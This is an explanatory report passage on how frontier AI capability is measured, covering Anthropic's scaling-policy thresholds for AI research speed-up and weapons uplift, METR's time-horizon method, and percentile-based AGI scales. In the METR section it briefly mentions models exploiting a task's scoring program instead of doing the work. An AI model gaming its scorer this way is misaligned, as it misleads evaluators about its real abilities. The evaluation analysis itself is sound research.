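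Unreleased models made a large difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump at Mythos Preview. Internal models rule out that reading and helped raise the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic publication.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that Anthropic appears to have already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Anthropic made a slightly weaker claim in its filing to sell shares to the public, stating that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

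The public numbers don't settle whether the threshold has been met. The threshold is a doubling, and the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to either side of 2. METR's comparison period also doesn't quite match the policy's, which requires a rate without significant help from AI, because Anthropic's programmers were already using Claude in 2025. If this sped up their research, the true acceleration over unaided work is greater than 1.9. But the policy also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, which is a forecast. Cotra's conclusion is probably the better reading, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, though a careful reader could disagree.

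Cotra also estimates how much faster individual researchers must work for overall progress to double. Because some progress comes from more training compute, research has to advance perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Research depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays on its previous trend, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers need to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as a laboratory uses them up, so Cotra's rough estimate is 10 times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about 12.

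The agreement is striking, but the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour matters more than computing power, with an exponent for labour of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a research speed-up of 2.5 requires researchers to work only 3.7 times as fast instead of 6.3 times. The ambiguity in version 3.0 therefore mattered, because it is very difficult to convert between a threshold based on productivity and one based on progress.

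Anthropic's August statement on the threshold shows the trouble with reporting an uncertain estimate as a yes or no. The company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

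In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed what they called the company's early-warning threshold. These judgments are consistent, because a threshold meant to give early warning should be crossed while the danger is still low.

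### Helping a novice

Weapons thresholds depend on how much more a person can do with a model than without it, which researchers call uplift, rather than on whether the model matches anyone's ability. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic compared what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to a model to what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources". It assumed that they had a basic scientific education, money and up to a year, but no specialist training. OpenAI's 2025 framework also refers to novices with a basic technical background, but its baseline is what they could do with the tools available in 2021.

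Measured uplift depends as much on the control group as on the model. Search engines now answer many questions with AI, and the web contains a lot of text written by models. A control group with ordinary internet access in 2026 therefore gets some AI help unless the experimenters block it. Many science students have also learned with chatbots for years. Both changes improve the control group's performance, so the measured uplift shrinks even though a person working with a model is more capable than ever.

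The policies also don't define how much uplift is "significant". A model that raises a novice's chance of success from 2% to 6% triples it, adding four percentage points, while one that raises it from 30% to 60% doubles it, adding thirty. The first increase looks worse as a ratio, but a company could reasonably care more about the second because far more attempts would succeed.

Early trials tested planning on paper. In a trial OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the steps involved in a biological threat. Half of them used only the internet, and half also used GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

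Anthropic measured a larger effect with Claude Opus 4. Groups of about ten people had up to two days to draft a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so in May 2025 it applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI made a similar decision for ChatGPT agent two months later.

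Someone who writes a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on harmless tasks in a real laboratory. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The group with language models did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated that its success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times that of the control group, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

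The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but less so than the headline comparison suggests, because so few people in either group finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. By the time it was published in February 2026, every major developer had released better models, and the models of December 2026 are better still. Laboratory trials provide the most relevant evidence for this kind of threshold, but their results always arrive after people have stopped using the models tested.

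Tests at a computer are faster and suggest much larger effects. In a trial by Scale AI and SecureBio, also published in February 2026, novices with language models answered biology questions about 4.2 times as accurately as those without. On three of the four tests with expert scores, the assisted novices beat experts who had only the internet. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices weren't making full use of them.

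Written tests had already shown that models can outperform specialists. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems, expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to suit their expertise. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% in April 2025 and did better than 94% of the experts. The model can therefore supply the knowledge, but the threshold depends on what a novice can do with it. A novice may not know which question to ask, recognise a wrong answer or have the manual skill to follow a right one. The Active Site trial suggests that these obstacles were still substantial in 2025. A model that can watch the work through a camera and correct mistakes as they happen might remove some of these obstacles without scoring any higher on a written test.

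Companies have mostly responded by acting before they are sure. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation, records that the company judged Mythos Preview likely to have crossed its threshold for helping novices make known weapons. gentic.news reports that Anthropic later judged Mythos 5 to have crossed this threshold but not the one for novel weapons, and added protections for both. The outlet argues that gaps in measurement push companies towards finding that a threshold has not been crossed, because without a decisive test they can't prove that it has. It recommends intermediate warning levels, so that uncertainty makes companies more cautious rather than less.

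### "Under a very literal reading"

The February 2026 version of the novel-weapons threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes like COVID-19. In April, Anthropic said that one of its models met this threshold "under a very literal reading".

Almost any capable research assistant could significantly help an expert team by summarising papers and checking calculations. The threshold did not require the help to be decisive, and it had no dated baseline. A literal reader could therefore count a model as meeting the threshold if it saved the team some months of work, even if the team would still have failed at a step the model couldn't help with.

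Anthropic rewrote the threshold in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May.

| Part of the definition | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significant help | Substitutes for scarce human expertise from design to deployment |
| Team | For example, moderately resourced and expert-backed | Well-resourced, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
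| Specialist the team would otherwise need | Not stated | One of a small number, such as hundreds, of world-leading experts |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Compared with | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The May definition is clearer about whom the model must replace and when. It also requires the model to replace a specialist, whereas the February definition only required it to assist. A model that halves the time an expert team needs for every step could meet the February definition but not the May one, if the team still has to recruit the specialist. But the May definition also lowered the bar for harm, so it newly covers a model that could replace the specialist in making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19.

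ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic, in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.8, called the change a clarification. On its policy updates page, the company calls it a revision "to better track the threat model of concern". "Revision" is more accurate, because a company that accepts that a model meets the literal wording, and then adopts wording under which later models don't qualify, has changed the threshold, whether or not the new one is better. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the threshold now covers only models that substitute for scarce expertise and ignores other ways a model could make novel weapons easier to produce.

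### Whether a movable line can be a floor

Critics argue that a threshold can't ensure a minimum level of safety if the company that set it can lower or replace it as soon as a model approaches it. In 2024, commenters on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* raised a version of this problem with what they called the LeCun test, after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who is sceptical of catastrophic risk. A policy passes if it would keep the public safe even at a company run by someone who doesn't share its authors' worries. The post's author thought Anthropic's policy failed because the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the main decisions.

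Anthropic replies that the early wording proved ambiguous and that nobody could have known this before trying to apply it. The same discussion provides good evidence that the wording needed work, because the author, a careful critic who wanted to hold the company to its words, misread them. The author had accused Anthropic of quietly turning a threshold for autonomy into a mere warning level. Another commenter checked the 2023 text and found that the threshold referred to a broad class of tasks, while the warning level referred to five particular tasks that Anthropic had used as a sample. The author then withdrew the accusation.

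Ambiguity doesn't explain every change, though. "An entry-level remote-only Researcher" was vague, but Anthropic could have made it precise by publishing a list of tasks and a pass mark. It chose a different and mostly higher threshold, at a time when it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached the old one. The July revision to the speed test also made the threshold harder to cross. The April wording is a partial exception, because a model that only prevented a slowdown could count under it.

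Anthropic also changed what happens when a model crosses the threshold. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0, it has presented the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. When a model crosses the research threshold, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report, and it has promised to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong case for safety.

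The public log of changes is a real protection because anyone can compare the versions. Outsiders could not do this with the profit test in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract. For a year after any change, Anthropic could also judge each new model under both the previous and current wording. Readers would then know which findings came from the model and which came from changes in the wording.

California's SB 53 helps only to a limited extent, because large frontier developers choose their own thresholds. They must follow the safety frameworks they publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Anthropic also handles these legal requirements in separate compliance documents, so the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy remain voluntary.

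## METR's time horizon, which counts capability in hours of human work

Anthropic's research threshold is a yes-or-no test of whether a model can replace specified staff. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, instead uses human work as a scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the number of hours skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This number can keep rising as models improve, and nobody has to choose a human job in advance as the limit.

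A time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long a person needs for it. The name is slightly misleading because it suggests how long a model can work alone. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in less than an hour.

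### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first collects tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite it adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, ranging from questions that take a person seconds to projects that take up to 30 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the answer. Because many tasks resemble one another, METR groups them into 79 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

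METR then pays skilled people to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If two people take 2 and 8 hours, the result is 4 hours rather than 5. About four people typically attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

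Next, the model attempts every task several times. METR's results page gives six runs as standard, while *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives eight as typical. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work, and check that its inference budget was large enough. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

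Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log2(h/t)))

Here t is the time a person needs and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half. The table uses a model with a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6.

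| Human time | log2(h/t) | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 | 92% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 77% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | −2 | 23% |
| 64 hours | −4 | 8% |

The same curve gives horizons at other levels of reliability. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so log2(h/t) must equal ln(4)/0.6, or about 2.3. The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or about 48 minutes. The same calculation gives a 99% horizon of 71 seconds.

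METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because a few broken tasks could determine the result. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's creators, estimates in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring them would require about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Someone who can delegate work only if the AI succeeds 98% of the time therefore learns little from a headline time horizon of four hours.

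On tasks near its 50% horizon, a model tends to succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If runs were independent, about 60% of sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Rerunning a model on a task it has failed therefore helps less than one would expect from a 50% success rate, and a user needs to know which tasks it can do.

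### How the suite ran out of long tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found that the best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's announcement of the same title (2025) gave a reason why task length should predict success. Agents seemed to have more trouble stringing together many actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step.

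Most of the paper's tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes, and the best models were approaching that length. METR replaced the task suite in January 2026. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a later analysis of the data, counts 170 tasks in the old suite and 228 in the new one, with 155 in both. METR therefore dropped or changed 15 tasks and added 73.

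The new suite also showed faster progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, puts recent growth at tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the seven-month trend. Tenfold growth a year means doubling about every 3.6 months. The commentary forecast a slowdown once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, because developers could then no longer increase its compute so quickly.

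The revised suite lasted only about three months before METR warned that it couldn't measure the best models reliably.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (May 2026) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

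Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, so one extra success changes the success rate on the longest tasks by 20 percentage points. Repeated runs add little information because they usually agree. The top of the interval for Mythos Preview is 6.5 times the bottom, a gap equal to nearly ten months of progress at a doubling every 3.6 months. The figure of about 17 hours that Bello cites for this model is therefore less exact than it looks, and METR added a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

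METR's staff had expected this. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) didn't take Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally, because there were few long tasks and METR had guessed, not measured, how long most of them take humans. In January Cotra had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, but by early March that seemed much too low. When METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic in October, it mainly used a capability index instead of the time horizon.

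### The November 2026 update

METR published a larger set of tests on 20 November in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks.

The trend continued on tasks that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons have doubled roughly every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier measurements. Going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at this rate, which is the time between the first paper and the update. With the original doubling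 time of seven months, it would have taken more than three years.

The human times behind the work-week figure are less certain than those for short tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer", so the scale now depends more on people's estimates for work that few or none of them have timed.

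Experts can misjudge these times. For *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial modelling, experts estimated that the tasks would take 12.5 hours on average. Analysts actually took over 18 hours on average, with a range from 6.5 to 35. Some of the difference came from the rubrics they had to follow, and some from extras such as slides. The order of the tasks also affected the times. Analysts finished one model in about seven hours partly because they had just built another with similar logic.

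Researchers can also infer missing human times from the results of AI models. *BRIDGE* (2026) first estimates the difficulty of each task from which models solve it. It then uses METR's timed tasks to convert difficulty into hours, and applies the conversion to benchmarks that nobody has timed exactly. This costs less than timing people, but the estimates depend less directly on how long people take. If new models suddenly become good at a kind of programming, the method could assign it fewer human hours, even though people take as long as before.

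Models did worse on judgement. In one test, they designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers to score, and Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than humans did. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal's summary that no model cleared the bar omits this change.

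These results also show a weakness in using hours as the unit. A mediocre researcher and an excellent one might each spend an afternoon designing an evaluation, and only the excellent researcher's design might be worth running. Hours don't measure that difference in quality. A time horizon works best when an answer is either right or wrong and a slower person can still reach the right one. METR's Matt Putz expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends for work that is hard to verify.

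### Whose hours they are

METR timed professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They were much better at these tasks than a typical adult, but they started each one without knowing the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors and thinks its times probably overestimate how long an expert needs in an ordinary job.

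Suppose a contractor needs eight hours to fix a fault in an unfamiliar program, while the engineer who wrote the program needs two. A model that fixes half of such faults has a time horizon of eight hours when measured against the contractor and two hours when measured against the engineer. Both figures are correct, but a manager deciding whether to replace the engineer needs the second. Kwa adds that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would also be faster than METR's contractors.

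METR leaves failed attempts out of the human times. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish in 3 and 5 hours, and the other two each give up after 8. The geometric mean of the successful times is 3.9 hours. If the two who gave up would have needed at least 8 hours each, the mean for all four is at least 5.6 hours, or 44% more. Kwa defends the omission by arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the length of the task, in which case the extra hours would be spurious.

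The conditions of the test can also affect who succeeds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the original paper, describes bonuses for speed or success and an eight-hour cut-off. If a typical person needs ten hours for a task, only unusually fast people can finish within eight, and their times make the task look shorter than it is.

People, like models, become less reliable on longer tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares a model's success rate at each task length with that of METR's contractors. It defines the horizon as the longest task on which the model is still more reliable than people. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

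The faster figure arises partly because, when two curves have similar slopes, a small improvement in one moves their crossing point a long way. Let x be log2 of the human time in hours, and suppose the logarithm of the odds of success is 1 − 0.4x for people and 2 − 0.6x for a model. The curves cross at 32 hours. If the model improves to 2.2 − 0.6x, they cross at 64 hours, although its 50% horizon has risen only from about 10 to 12.7 hours. The crossing point is useful for assessing reliability, but it is too sensitive to serve as a general scale of progress.

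The unit also depends on whether people may use AI. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports that they could use language models on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks in METR's suite. Help from AI makes people faster, which shortens the recorded length of the task and lowers every model's horizon. In the extreme case, a person could hand a task that once took a week to the model under test and spend only a few minutes checking the result, and METR would record the task as taking a few minutes.

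A stable scale therefore needs to fix which tools the people being timed can use, much as company safety policies use dated baselines. This is difficult because some people may refuse to work without AI, as some programmers did in METR's trial. Timings made before people relied on AI are becoming more valuable, since METR can't easily collect more.

### How much errors in the human times matter

These choices affect the trend much less than they affect the horizons themselves. If the human time for every task were doubled, every horizon would double too, but the ratio between any two models' horizons would stay the same, and so would the doubling time.

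ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this on METR's data by including the failed attempts, the small number of timings and the tasks that no person completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves moved much more:

- The confidence intervals widened by 14% when they included uncertainty about the human times.
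- Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error of a factor of 2.3 would be serious in a contract or law with a threshold in hours, because a model with a measured horizon of 16 hours could really be at 7 or 37. But if horizons double every 3.6 months, the same error shifts the predicted date of passing a threshold by only about four months. The measure is therefore better for predicting roughly when models will pass a level than for deciding whether a particular model has passed it.

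An error that grows with the length of the task would affect the trend too. Suppose METR's times are right for one-hour tasks but double the true time for 16-hour tasks. A time horizon that appears to have grown from 1 hour to 16, which is four doublings, has really grown from 1 hour to 8, which is three. If that took 14 months, the doubling time is about 4.7 months instead of 3.5.

METR's Kwa reports that Tom Cunningham, also of METR, has suggested that the apparent acceleration in 2025 could be partly an error, since most of the longer tasks have no timings. ErnestScribbler points to a possible bias in the other direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to its best contractors, their times would be shorter than a typical contractor's, and real progress would be faster than the chart shows. Outsiders could test this only if METR released more data on who attempted which tasks.

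### Whether each doubling means the same thing

METR assumes in its curve that each doubling of human time is an equal step in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with curves that could bend, including one from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and system ability together. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

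Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than the METR-style curve on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the generation of GPT-4. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the correction changes estimates for older systems more than for current ones. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

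They also estimated each system's ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996), and more closely than the corrected horizons they had calculated. METR's chart seems to track something real about the systems, but it may measure general ability on these tasks better than it measures hours. This matters little for following the trend, but it does matter for a rule that refers to hours.

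The conversion could also change beyond 30 hours, where the old suite ended. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same pattern. Horizons could jump without much improvement in the models if difficulty levels off again between one week and one month, or stall while models keep improving if difficulty rises steeply.

A larger dispute concerns the 80% horizons. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR overstates them about tenfold because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and the hard ones lower reliability more than the easy ones raise it. Difficulty does vary, but Nguyen and Fithian's main model also allows for this, and its curves for the strongest systems are close to METR's, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold error. Even Moss estimates that the correction would change forecasts by at most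 about a year.

### The cost of timing a month of work

When the time horizon was doubling every seven months, a simple extrapolation had it reaching one month, or 167 working hours, in 2030. Starting from a work week in the autumn of 2026, two more doublings at the current rate would bring it to about a month in the spring of 2027. To observe this, METR would need month-long tasks and would have to know how long people take to complete them.

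Such timings are expensive. Kwa explained in a comment on abstractapplic (2025), *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, that METR had spent over $150,000 by May 2025 and had made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars. A single task would cost about $67,000 if four people each worked on it for 167 hours and were paid $100 an hour. Twenty such tasks would cost $1.3 million, and more if some of the people gave up after three weeks.

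More money can't make long tasks faster to time. A task that takes a person six months takes at least six months to time, and horizons would more than triple in that period at the current rate. METR would have to start timing people long before any model could attempt the work, or else rely on estimates, which are least certain for long projects.

It is also unclear what would count as a month-long task for one person. METR counts only work that people can't easily split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task. Most projects that occupy someone for months involve colleagues, changing goals and feedback from a manager, but the tasks in METR's older suites were all self-contained. Kwa points out that a three-year horizon could mean that a model replaces a person who gets normal supervision, or one who works entirely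 alone. The suite had no tasks with repeated human feedback, so it offered no way to choose between these meanings.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. These projects would take one person weeks or months, and the agents did them imperfectly but better than their measured horizons suggested. However, the projects are unusually well specified, since a compiler can be judged by whether the programs it produces work. Success on a suite made only of such projects would be weak evidence that an agent could do a month of management or scientific research.

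### What the unit misses

A model's horizon can vary greatly between kinds of work. In a follow-up study, METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the method to mathematical programming puzzles and likewise treats its horizons as summaries of performance on one benchmark, which depend on the choice of human baseline.

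The time a task takes humans sometimes hardly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR found only a weak relationship for questions about videos. OpenAI found no correlation between its models' success on freelance programming jobs and the price of those jobs, which should roughly reflect the hours involved. A time horizon for such work could be stated in hours, but it would mean little.

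The gap is also large inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from a capability index with data from OpenAI and Google on their real work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. This is strong evidence against reading a one-week horizon as the ability to take over a week of an employee's work. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the comparison uses extrapolations and the companies' tasks are messier than METR's.

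Developers can widen this gap by training on the kinds of tasks METR uses. Any task that a program can score can also serve as practice in reinforcement learning, so a model may improve more on the test than on ordinary work. Kwa acknowledges that it is hard to make gradable tasks that don't overestimate real performance, because METR would have to build more realistic ones than the laboratories use for training. In a reply to readers of Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, its author goes further and argues that similar trends in other fields are weak confirmation, because those benchmarks often use guessed human times too and laboratories aggressively tune their models for all of them.

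Hours of human work can't measure tasks that no person could do in any amount of time, such as AlphaFold 2's protein structure predictions. When METR's contractors fail at a task, METR can ask an expert to estimate how long it would take, but the estimate is meaningful only if some person could eventually succeed.

The time horizon also leaves out scale. Suppose a security specialist needs an hour to search one program for flaws, and an AI system searches ten thousand programs overnight. One specialist would need about five working years to do the same. Since the searches are independent, each one counts as a one-hour task under METR's rule, and the system can have the same horizon as one that searches a single program a day.

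## Research scales that rank AI against the human population

A time horizon rates a model by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. Other research scales rate a model by the share of people it outperforms, such as 90% of skilled adults. These scales can cover abilities such as memory and hearing, which are hard to express in hours of work, but their results depend on which people the model is compared with.

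### Percentiles of skilled adults

The best-known scale of this kind is Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of non-physical tasks it can do, including learning new skills.

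| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
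| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A system at the 50th percentile for English writing does better than half of the adults who are literate and fluent in English.

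A general system's level is the one it reaches on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but don't specify it. Suppose a system outperforms everyone on 60 of 100 tasks but is no better than an unskilled person on the other 40. It is an artificial superintelligence if "most" means more than half, but only Emerging if "most" means 90%.

The paper also leaves the set of tasks open, proposing a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. This would delay saturation, but ratings from different years would be based on different tests. The table in the September 2025 revision still listed chatbots from 2023 as the most advanced general systems. Current models would probably reach the Competent level or higher on many tasks, but nobody can determine their overall level without a fixed list of tasks and a required share of them.

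The scale rates what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it, which avoids one difficulty with definitions based on economic effects. This distinction has a large effect on forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. Both dates now look very late, but they are 69 years apart even though both definitions refer to human work.

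The scale can't rank systems within its highest level, where each one outperforms everyone, because a percentile can't exceed 100. In 2017, AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the other 72. AlphaZero was clearly the stronger program, but both are at level 5. Chess programmers can still rank such programs by having them play each other, which requires no human baseline.

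It is also hard to establish that a system outperforms everyone. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes testing AI systems and a large sample of people on ten cognitive faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition. The paper considers requiring a system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty, but notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. If a system beats all 1,000 people in a random sample, the true share of people who could beat it may still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which is 18 million people out of six billion adults.

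### Ten abilities and a total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies the list of abilities that *Levels of AGI* lacks. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in each. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory groups dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a story, into broad ones, such as long-term memory, with general intelligence at the top.

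According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of the theory includes 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They arranged the rest into ten abilities worth 10% each, so a system that passes every test scores 100% and counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
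| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026. Developers have released much better models since GPT-5, so 57% is a poor guide to how close current systems are to AGI by this definition.

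The definition should outlast an ordinary benchmark because it specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. If a test leaks into training data, evaluators can rephrase it or use a better one. But people grade the tasks, so two careful graders may give the same model different scores.

The total also depends on the weights. Knowledge, literacy and mathematics, which people learn at school and models learn from text, make up 30% of it. Counting these three as one ability out of eight would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 47% and GPT-4's from 27% to 19%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, and chose equal ones to emphasise breadth.

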